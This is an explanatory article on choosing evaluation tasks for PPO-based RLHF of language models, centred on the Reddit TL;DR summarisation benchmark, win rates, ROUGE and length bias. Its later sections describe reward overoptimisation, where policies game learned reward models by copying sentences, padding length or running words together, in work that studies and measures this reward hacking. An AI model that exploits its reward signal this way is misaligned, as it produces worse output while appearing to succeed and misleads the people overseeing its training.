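# Choosing evaluation tasks to measure learning progress in RLHF training of language models

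## PPO-based RLHF and the parts of an evaluation task

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of current "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other parts are supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a newer form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a program's check.

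PPO-based RLHF produces a running score that rises if the optimiser works. The responses may not have improved, however, because the score is a learned approximation of human judgement. Researchers therefore measure progress on separate evaluation tasks, each consisting of a set of prompts and a way to grade the responses. The main tasks are summarising Reddit posts, responding to chat requests and solving mathematics problems.

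### The training pipeline

A pretrained language model only continues text, so researchers first fine-tune it on human-written examples of the behaviour they want, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which openly reproduced an earlier OpenAI summarisation experiment, used 116,722 Reddit posts with human summaries for this step. Researchers then continue training one copy of the SFT model, called the "policy", and keep another copy frozen as the "reference model" to measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

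Next come the preference pairs. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an output layer that gives a single number, learns from these choices by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected, and r is the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers y⁺. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 100 to every score would not change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and researchers set one by convention.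 Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human summaries averaged zero.

In the last step the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. The policy does not maximise the raw score, though. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, wrote the quantity to maximise as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

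where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, a response that the policy has made about 500 million times likelier than the reference model would (a log ratio of 20) costs one point of reward. That sounds lenient, but probabilities of whole responses multiply over dozens of tokens, the word fragments a model writes in, and small shifts at each token add up fast. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance between policy and reference model.

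The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where its scores are meaningful, and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. It can also enforce requirements that the reward leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Without it, a model they trained for positive sentiment produced strings of happy fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

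Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that maximises the reward. In each round, the policy responds to a batch of prompts. Another network, the value function, predicts at every token how much reward the response will have received by its end. PPO makes a token more likely if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. This difference between outcome and prediction is called the "advantage". PPO takes several such steps on the same batch. To limit how far the policy changes, it drops a token from the update once the token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction (20% in Huang and colleagues' runs). The policy then writes a new batch of responses. In Huang and colleagues' runs, each policy wrote a million summaries, going through their posts between eight and nine times.

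### What a reward score means

Huang and colleagues print a post by a 22-year-old who lives with a girlfriend of five years and has fallen for a friend. Their one-billion-parameter SFT model summarised it in a sentence about having feelings for a friend and not knowing how to get rid of them. After PPO, the same model wrote a summary nearly twice as long that also mentioned the relationship, the distress and the request for advice. A larger reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored the SFT summary at −3.42 and the PPO summary at 2.87. The gap is 6.29, and σ(6.29) is 0.998, so the pairwise formula predicts that annotators would prefer the PPO summary 99.8% of the time. The human summary scored −1.66, so the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the PPO summary to the human one 98.9% of the time.

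The 99.8% is the reward model's prediction of what annotators would prefer. No annotator compared these summaries, and there are good reasons to doubt the figure's precision. On held-out human comparisons, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models picked the summary people had preferred 68.9% of the time. This is a fairly harsh test, because the held-out comparisons include summaries from many systems absent from the training pairs, but a new policy's summaries are absent from those pairs too. Huang and colleagues checked calibration and found that larger score gaps went with higher accuracy, but accuracy did not match what the formula implies for a given gap. The PPO summary also comes from a policy trained to score well with a reward model, so any errors in such scores probably favour it.

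Measuring the preference would require showing both summaries to people and counting how many prefer each. The result might well favour the PPO summary, which covers more of the post. But a hundred judgements would barely be enough to distinguish 99.8% from 95%, and the third digit of 99.8% is not reliable.

### The parts of an evaluation task

The name of a task usually refers to its prompts. The meaning of a result also depends on four other choices, which the table lists for three cases.

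| Part | Sentiment continuation, Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Short excerpts from books | Reddit posts kept out of training | Problems kept out of training |
| Source of reward | Reward model fitted to hired labellers' choices | Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Reward model, or a fixed check of the final answer |
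| Comparison response or answer key | Continuation by the model before RLHF | Human-written summary | Known final answer |
| Judge | The same pool of labellers | GPT-3.5, a language model | A program that matches answers |
| Metric | Win rate | Win rate | Accuracy |

The source of reward is strictly part of training, but the table includes it because a result is more convincing when the judge is independent of that source. In the sentiment column, the same group of people is both the source of reward and the judge, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". A good result there shows that the policy has learned what those labellers pick, but not whether their picks capture what the researchers wanted.

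Win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to the comparison response. It means little unless the reader knows what produced the comparison response. With the same kind of judge, one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers beat the model it had started from on 96% of Reddit posts but beat a rule that copies the post's first three sentences on only 45%, so either figure alone would be misleading.

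For problems with an answer key, the usual metric is single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a problem is correct. Researchers estimate it by sampling one or more answers per problem and averaging the results. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Using an answer key keeps a judge's taste from affecting the score, but makes the score depend on answer format. Lambert notes that a program that looks for the answer in one fixed form will mark correct answers in other forms as wrong, which can sharply lower scores by itself. Some of a gain in pass@1 may therefore come from the policy learning the expected answer format.

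Evaluators take prompts from a held-out set, which training did not use, to guard against a policy that does well only on its training prompts. This does not protect against a flawed reward or judge, because a habit that a flawed judge overrates will be overrated on new prompts too. A held-out set is also of little help once researchers have used it many times to choose between versions of a model, so careful groups use a development set for choosing and a separate set for the final test. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks a company has used for which purpose. The pretraining data may also have included the held-out prompts, a problem that mostly affects the mathematics benchmarks.

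### Three uses of a task

Researchers use these tasks to check that the optimiser works, to compare training methods, and to judge whether the final model is better. A task that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another. The sentiment and descriptiveness tasks of 2019 are good examples, partly because they were so simple.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and had it write 24 more. Labellers saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one for one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one for the other. These tasks are convenient because a labeller can judge a sentence or so at a glance, no one has to write reference answers, and 5,000 labels were enough. According to OpenAI's post on the work, labellers preferred the trained models to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for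 descriptiveness, and the same labellers had provided the training labels.

To check the optimiser, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a program. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and declared its output (the log odds that a text is positive) to be the true reward. They could then compare a policy that trained directly on this reward with one that had to learn it from simulated comparisons, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons closed most of the gap. A known reward has another advantage: the best possible policy at a given penalty has a formula,

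π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

which means that it takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them towards high-reward responses. By sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, Ziegler and colleagues estimated how much reward an ideal optimiser would reach at each KL distance. PPO fell clearly short of that after two million continuations and came close with longer training. Tasks with human judges do not allow this test, because nobody knows their true reward.

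The same simplicity makes the style tasks useful for checking new code. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports a rewrite of OpenAI's program whose learning curves on sentiment and descriptiveness nearly match the original's. This is good evidence that the rewrite works, but not that the policy writes well. The reward in these curves also depends partly on punctuation. A continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 gets a fixed score of −1, so a policy can raise its reward just by placing a full stop in that range. Such checks are still worth running, as a bug in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs shows. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy stayed fluent while learning to write sexually explicit text, which the instructions told labellers to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after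 training had finished.

A task used to compare methods must also be sensitive to the differences between them. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all labels at the start, on the original model's outputs ("offline"), with collecting them throughout training as the policy changed ("online"). On the style tasks the two performed about equally, with the offline model winning 50% of comparisons for sentiment and 48% for descriptiveness. On summarisation the online model won 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. Someone who had run only the style tasks would have concluded that online collection was not worth the effort.

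Randomness between training runs may weaken the summarisation comparisons. A model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. With 1,024 posts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain this result. Ziegler and colleagues attribute it to noise and name randomness between training runs as the largest source of variance. They could not estimate this variance because repeating runs with human labellers cost too much. The advantage they found for online data collection may also be partly due to this randomness.

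The optimiser check cannot show whether the final model is better. The policy trained on the Amazon classifier was optimised successfully, yet labellers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices in 77% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues saw a more extreme case. Two of their one-billion-parameter runs reached a higher penalised reward R than the others, so the optimisation had worked, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running words together without spaces, an instance of overoptimisation. Their KL distances had reached around 50 and 85, which at a β of 0.05 subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but the reward model's scores more than offset these penalties.

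### The summarisation experiments of 2019

Evaluating the final model requires a judge who shares the researchers' idea of quality, as the summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues illustrate. They trained GPT-2 with up to 60,000 labels to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, CNN and Daily Mail articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These rates are far too high for a model of that size and date, and the researchers called the result worrisome.

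Their models became what they call "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source but had some skill at skipping greetings and other preamble. Copied sentences made up 98% of the sentences in summaries of news articles and 71% in summaries of Reddit posts. On both datasets, these models scored lower than plain supervised fine-tuning on ROUGE, a common automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, but labellers preferred them to it 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news.

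Copying helps keep summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for false statements, the copier was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased and often muddled who had done what. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the copier to the supervised model. But accuracy does not explain why the copier also beat human summaries. The researchers' explanation is that labellers could work quickly by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with another result, in which simply copying the first three sentences also beat the human summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

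Agreement rates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Chance agreement would be 25%. If the labellers had applied the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with a researcher at least as often as with each other. The 38% rate suggests that they shared a different standard, although its margin of error is five points, and on the sentiment task labellers agreed more often with researchers than with each other. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online set-up, in which labels were used for training before anyone could check their quality, and planned to collect labels in batches instead.

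## Summarising Reddit posts: the TL;DR task

A year after the experiments in which labellers rewarded copying, OpenAI's researchers returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used larger models, supervised the labellers much more closely and published the resulting data. Researchers call this version of the task TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write before a summary of their own post. Huang and colleagues, who chose the task for their reproduction, say it is now one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF methods.

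### The dataset

The task starts from about three million Reddit posts whose writers added a summary. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 duplicates and kept only posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader can follow. They also dropped follow-up posts, posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens. This left 287,790 posts, which they used for PPO, a step that needs no human summaries.

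Supervised fine-tuning needs human summaries, so they cut the set to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and held out about 5% for validation. The length limits remove many bad examples. Summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and the reward model later scored the removed summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average, which means they would lose about 62% of comparisons under the pairwise formula. The limits also make it possible to separate quality from length, because PPO policies tend to write close to the upper limit and a fair comparison needs human summaries of similar length.

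The policy must write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post as faithfully as possible to someone who will read only the summary. The subject matter is narrow. About two-thirds of the training posts are about relationships, and 54% come from one forum, r/relationships.

Most summarisation research at the time used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Stiennon and colleagues decided against training on these because copying an article's first three sentences already works too well. Their labellers gave these openings an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale, and the reference summaries 5.54. Some of this gap comes from length, since the openings averaged 475 characters and the references 314. But a regression that adjusted for length still estimated the openings' score at 5.68 for 314 characters.

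The researchers suspected a labelling error, so they checked 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the opening at least three points above the reference, and their reasons were sound. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in it. The references in this dataset are highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include headlines. A model that imitated these references perfectly would do no better than a program that copies the opening three sentences.

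On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, although it had done well in 2019. The main reason is probably that OpenAI changed how it trained its labellers, though the filtering of posts may also have contributed.

### Labelling and agreement

Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would resolve without noticing. The labeller then read the post and used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements with labellers, and dismissed the labellers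 who performed worst. They also collected labels in large batches between training rounds, as OpenAI had planned after 2019. The dataset has 64,832 comparisons and took labellers thousands of hours.

To check the labels, the researchers judged some of the same pairs themselves. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error two points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error four points). Chance agreement would be 50%. The 2019 rates are not directly comparable because they are for a choice among four summaries, but the gap between researchers and labellers seen then has disappeared.

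The task is still noisy. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest, and averaged about 73% over the training data. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from details that one reader noticed and another missed. Such random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so the rates below may understate how consistently one model beats another.

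### The human results

The main metric is the win rate, which is how often labellers prefer the model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model won 61% of these comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model won about 70%.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate Reddit users, including the careless ones, and a perfect imitator would win half the time against their summaries. PPO can do better because it learns from people's choices between summaries. The experiment lacks a supervised model trained on carefully written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues note that a fair baseline of this kind would have required about as much labeller time as the comparisons did, which they could not afford. The result is therefore strong evidence that RLHF beats imitating the available summaries,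 but much weaker evidence that it beats imitating good ones.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 in four respects:

- Coverage is how much of the important information in the post the summary contains.
- Accuracy is whether the summary's statements match the post. Any invented detail, however small, limits the rating to 5.
- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand by itself.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

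The PPO models beat the supervised models on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger PPO model received a perfect overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human references. All the models did well on coherence, so that rating hardly distinguishes them, while coverage was closely correlated with the overall rating. The task therefore largely measures how much of a post a model can fit into 48 tokens.

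The PPO models did not become "smart copiers", as the 2019 models had. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear, in the same order, in the post. This share was 46% for the larger PPO model and 49% for its supervised counterpart. In the smaller model, PPO raised it slightly, from 49% to 53%.

### Controlling for length

If coverage drives the ratings, longer summaries have an advantage, and the PPO models did learn to write them. The reward model probably encouraged this beyond what people wanted. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit lengthened the summary, the larger reward model and a second group of people each preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When an edit shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only about 65%.

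To estimate how much of the win rate comes from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It can be written as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( q_A − q_B + c · log(length_A / length_B) )

where q_A and q_B are fitted quality scores for the two policies that wrote the summaries, and c is the fitted effect of length. If both summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality scores remains. With this adjustment, the win rate of the larger PPO model falls by about five points, to 65%. Length explains about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

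The length adjustment assumes that extra length has the same effect regardless of who wrote the summary, and it does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If a policy improves its summary by using ten more words to mention what the poster is asking for, the regression may remove some of the credit. The 65% is best read as an estimate of how well the model would do if it had to be as brief as the references. For a task with a hard limit of 48 tokens, the unadjusted 70% is also a reasonable measure.

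### Why ROUGE fails

Human comparisons are slow, and summarisation researchers had long relied on ROUGE. In its basic form,

ROUGE-N = (matching n-word sequences) / (n-word sequences in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report an F-score, which also accounts for the share of the summary's words that match, so that a summary cannot score higher just by being long.

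One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples illustrates the problem. A nervous 20-year-old asks for tips for his first ever date, a trip to the beach. His own summary, which serves as the reference, has 21 words. The supervised summary and the PPO summary each match 11 of them, so both have a ROUGE-1 of 52%. Unlike the supervised summary, the PPO summary mentions that this is his first date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. But "cycling" doesn't count as a match because the reference leaves it out, and "nervous" doesn't count because the reference has "terrified". The PPO summary's F-score is slightly lower because it is longer.

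Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE by taking pairs of summaries from the same model and checking how often labellers preferred the one with the higher score. This happened only about 57% of the time for the supervised models and 50% of the time for the larger PPO model, which is no better than chance.

Part of this fall may be because the PPO model's summaries are harder to tell apart. Agreement between labellers also fell, from around 70% to 60%, though with a standard error of six points. But labellers' preferences on these pairs were still partly predictable, though not with ROUGE. The larger reward model matched them on 62% of the pairs, and picking the longer summary matched them on 56%.

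The PPO models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, so a researcher using only ROUGE would have concluded that PPO made the summaries slightly worse. ROUGE is still usable for the supervised stage, where the aim is to reproduce the reference summaries. Huang and colleagues found that supervised models' ROUGE scores rise with model size, as expected. Reward models are a better measure of summary quality, but they can also mislead. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard enough against theirs, labellers' preference for the summaries eventually fell.

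### The open reproduction

The original experiment needed about 320 GPU-days for PPO on the larger model, on top of the labelling. Huang and colleagues reused the published comparisons and replaced the human judges with GPT-3.5. They trained models from the openly available Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran every stage with four random seeds and a single learning rate. They gave GPT-3.5 the post, with the policy's summary and the reference in random order, and it chose the better summary on accuracy, coverage and coherence.

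Win rates rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons, as judged by GPT-3.5. This figure cannot be compared with Stiennon and colleagues' 70%, which came from human judges. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. At the smallest size, two of the runs failed because of overoptimisation.

The effect of policy size is also hard to isolate, because the reward models grew along with the policies. Their accuracy on held-out human choices rose from 62.8% to 66.9% and then 68.9%, so a larger policy had more capacity and was also trained with a more accurate reward model. The reward models' agreement with the judge, GPT-3.5, changed even more, from only about 40% of pairs for the smallest to 73% at 2.8 billion parameters and 77% at 6.9 billion. The 40% figure is below chance, which is strange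 for a model that predicts human choices fairly well, so it may reflect a measurement problem. If it is right, the smallest policies were trained with a reward model that tended to disagree with their judge, and some of the apparent effect of size comes from that mismatch.

Huang and colleagues controlled for length by plotting win rate against the log ratio of summary length to reference length. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models on average, but among the largest models, PPO had a higher win rate than SFT at every length. This makes it unlikely that PPO did better only because its summaries were longer.

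The PPO win rate also rose with summary length. Longer summaries may be better, or GPT-3.5 may be biased towards them, and the plot can't separate the two explanations. The first is plausible because Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also favoured longer summaries within the token limit, but GPT-3.5 may still have an additional bias towards length.

Differences in summary length can easily distort a comparison between training methods. In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues tried "reward whitening", which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Models trained this way had a lower win rate, but they also wrote shorter summaries, and at equal lengths they did about as well as the others.

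### Strengths and limits of the task

TL;DR is a good test of whether an RLHF pipeline works. The outputs are short, so training rounds and judging are quick. Bad summaries usually fail in recognisable ways, by leaving things out or making them up. Known results also give the pipeline a target, since a working PPO implementation should beat its SFT model at equal length, and larger models should do better. Huang and colleagues chose the task for these reasons, after noting how hard it is to judge something like an 800-line program.

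The TL;DR task covers only a small part of what RLHF is for. A policy that writes at most 48 tokens about one post never has to organise a long answer, keep track of a conversation or decide whether to refuse a request. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit-trained models also summarised news articles well without further training, which is some evidence that the skill carries over to other texts, but not that it carries over to tasks other than summarisation.

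Much of the skill may also come from pretraining. Huang and colleagues checked how the original pretrained model would have ranked each token in their tuned models' responses. It ranked most of them first, and the differences were concentrated at the beginning and end of the summary. They conclude that the ability to summarise arguably comes mostly from pretraining, which seems right for knowledge of language and content. However, the check gives the pretrained model the tuned model's preceding words, so it does not measure what the pretrained model would write alone. A few changed tokens at the start can determine what kind of text follows. For the post about the man who had fallen for a friend, the pretrained model alone produced repetitive relationship advice instead of a summary.

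The references are also a weak standard, as the 23% rate of perfect ratings suggests. The reference summary of the beach post describes a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which reads as if a long relationship had just ended. The post mentions a girlfriend of three years only in an aside explaining that they never went on dates. A policy can beat references like this one without being especially good.

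Finally, results depend on the judge. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with ReMax, another RLHF algorithm, and used both a published reward model and GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The table gives the share of posts on which each method beat the SFT model.

| Model | Judge | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Reward model | 65.8% | 62.7% |
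| Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reward model | 63.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 68.4% | 67.9% |

PPO scores three points better than ReMax on the smaller model and six points worse on the larger one when the reward model is the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, there is practically no difference on either. Reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model under both judges, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but the ranking of the two algorithms remains uncertain. The reward model is also less independent than it looks, because its training data included Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons.

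An overall win rate can also hide a loss of accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that two models scored about 8 and 12 points lower on automatic factual consistency on TL;DR after RLHF. Its proposed method raises consistency, but with a LLaMA model it won only 39% of comparisons with RLHF when ChatGPT judged overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, however, rated PPO summaries as more accurate than supervised ones. Automatic consistency scores are sometimes wrong, so these results do not settle whether RLHF makes summaries less truthful, but they are a good reason to measure accuracy separately.

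### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TL;DR regularly, mostly to compare new training methods with older ones on small models. Part of its appeal is that they can reuse models already trained on the task. For instance, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from a Pythia-2.8B policy and a reward model already trained on TL;DR, runs reinforcement learning with a 50-token limit, and uses GPT-4 to compare the results with the original summaries. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the task with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to study overoptimisation.

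Papers that use the TL;DR task can score it very differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) gives PPO a win rate of 57.3% with Pythia-2.8B, while Liu, Xu and colleagues report 70.4% for the same algorithm and model size. Both use GPT-4 as judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare PPO with the SFT model. The table in *Value Gradient Flow* lists the reference summaries as the comparison, although the accompanying text mentions the initial model. If the table is right, that paper's SFT model won 48.5% against the same references, and the pairwise formula implies that PPO would beat SFT about 59% of the time. That is still 11 points below 70.4%, so the choice of comparison response explains little of the gap, and most of it must come from differences in training or in the judge's instructions.

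Some evaluations are also very small. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) has GPT-4o judge 50 posts at a time and repeats this five times. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about seven percentage points with 50 posts and about three with all 250 judgements. Even 250 judgements are enough only to detect a large improvement, not to rank methods a few points apart.

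Other papers give the reference summaries more weight than they deserve. *SAW* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash both the post and the human summary and has it score the policy's summary on a ten-point scale. The instructions reserve the top scores for summaries that capture what the human reference mentions, so a careless Reddit user's omissions become part of the standard. *HAEPO* (2025), which trains Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, goes further and bases its reward on how closely a summary matches the reference in wording, meaning and length. Rewarding word overlap is open to the same objection as ROUGE.

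The TL;DR task still leaves room for improvement when it is used to test training methods on small models. In *Value Gradient Flow*, the same 2.8-billion-parameter model has a win rate of 57% to 68%, depending on the method. Better models have less room to improve. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), one group of models beats its SFT baseline on 75% to 87% of posts by GPT-4's judgement, and Huang and colleagues' best model was already close to 80% against the references in 2024. None of these papers tests a 2026 frontier model on TL;DR. Such a model would very likely beat the references on most posts, and the 48-token limit would leave it little opportunity to show further ability, so the task is probably of little use for telling the strongest models apart.

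Summarisation is not yet a solved problem, however. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank human references against summaries by five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used five other datasets, with material such as very long documents, groups of related documents and texts in many languages. The human summary ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. People rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. These texts are much harder to summarise than a Reddit post, so the quality of the references is not the only reason the results differ from those on TL;DR. Still, these models lost to the human references despite being vastly more capable than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that beat the TL;DR references in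 2020. A model's win over human summaries therefore means little unless we know how carefully those summaries were written.

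## When the reward rises and quality falls

Training automatically produces a proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. At first, the quality of the summaries rises with the proxy reward. Beyond some point, quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, and researchers call this stage overoptimisation. They find it by plotting an independent measure of quality against the KL distance between the policy and the reference model.

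### Overoptimisation and overfitting

Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with ordinary overfitting, and Stiennon and colleagues use the word "overfits" for it. Testing on held-out prompts detects only ordinary overfitting, where the policy earns less reward on new prompts than on its training prompts. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score is itself wrong. If a reward model overrates summaries that end with a plea for advice, a policy that adds such pleas will earn more reward even on posts it has never seen, while readers like its summaries less.

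Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate overfitting and overoptimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite set of examples, which stands in for general performance, while in overoptimisation it is a learned score that stands in for human preference.

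Best-of-n sampling makes the difference clear because it doesn't train the policy. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The policy has no training prompts to memorise, yet Gao and colleagues found that quality still falls once n is large enough. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and makes errors outside them. As n grows, the top response is more likely to have scored highest because of such an error.

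### The decline on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline with human labels. They used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved from its starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. The paper plots how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries alongside the rate the reward model predicted.

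Under light optimisation against the reward model, labellers liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimisation, their preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. This is worse than if the scores had become random, because further training would then have changed quality in no particular direction. Here, higher scores went with worse summaries, so training made the policy worse.

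A reward model can do well on ordinary tests and still give higher scores to worse text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, their final reward models preferred the original 93% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 97% at 6.7 billion. But those pairs contain human-written text with a small change, while a heavily optimised policy writes text unlike anything in the comparisons. The problem isn't limited to learned rewards. When best-of-n sampling picked summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, human preference peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward models.

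Huang and colleagues came across overoptimisation by accident in the two one-billion-parameter runs that had the highest rewards but very low win rates. One summary from these runs begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)" and continues without spaces to a closing request for opinions and advice. With spaces restored, it reads like a normal summary of a Reddit post. The comparisons used to train the reward model probably contain almost no text of this kind, so the model had little chance to learn that people dislike it.

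The reward model at this size was also weak, with accuracy on held-out human choices ranging from 51%, about chance, to 77%, depending on the batch of comparisons. Still, the four runs at this size differed only in their random seeds. A researcher who ran one seed might have seen either outcome, and one who ran all four and picked the run with the highest reward would have chosen a failed run.

### The gold reward model method

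Plotting a smooth curve of human preference requires many labels at many points in training. Gao and colleagues instead used a second reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. They defined the true quality of a response as the gold model's score.

The experiment then followed the normal RLHF pipeline. An initial policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 such comparisons, trained proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of them and kept the rest for validation. The proxies ranged from three million to three billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy,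 using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and used the gold model only to measure the quality of the policy's responses during optimisation.

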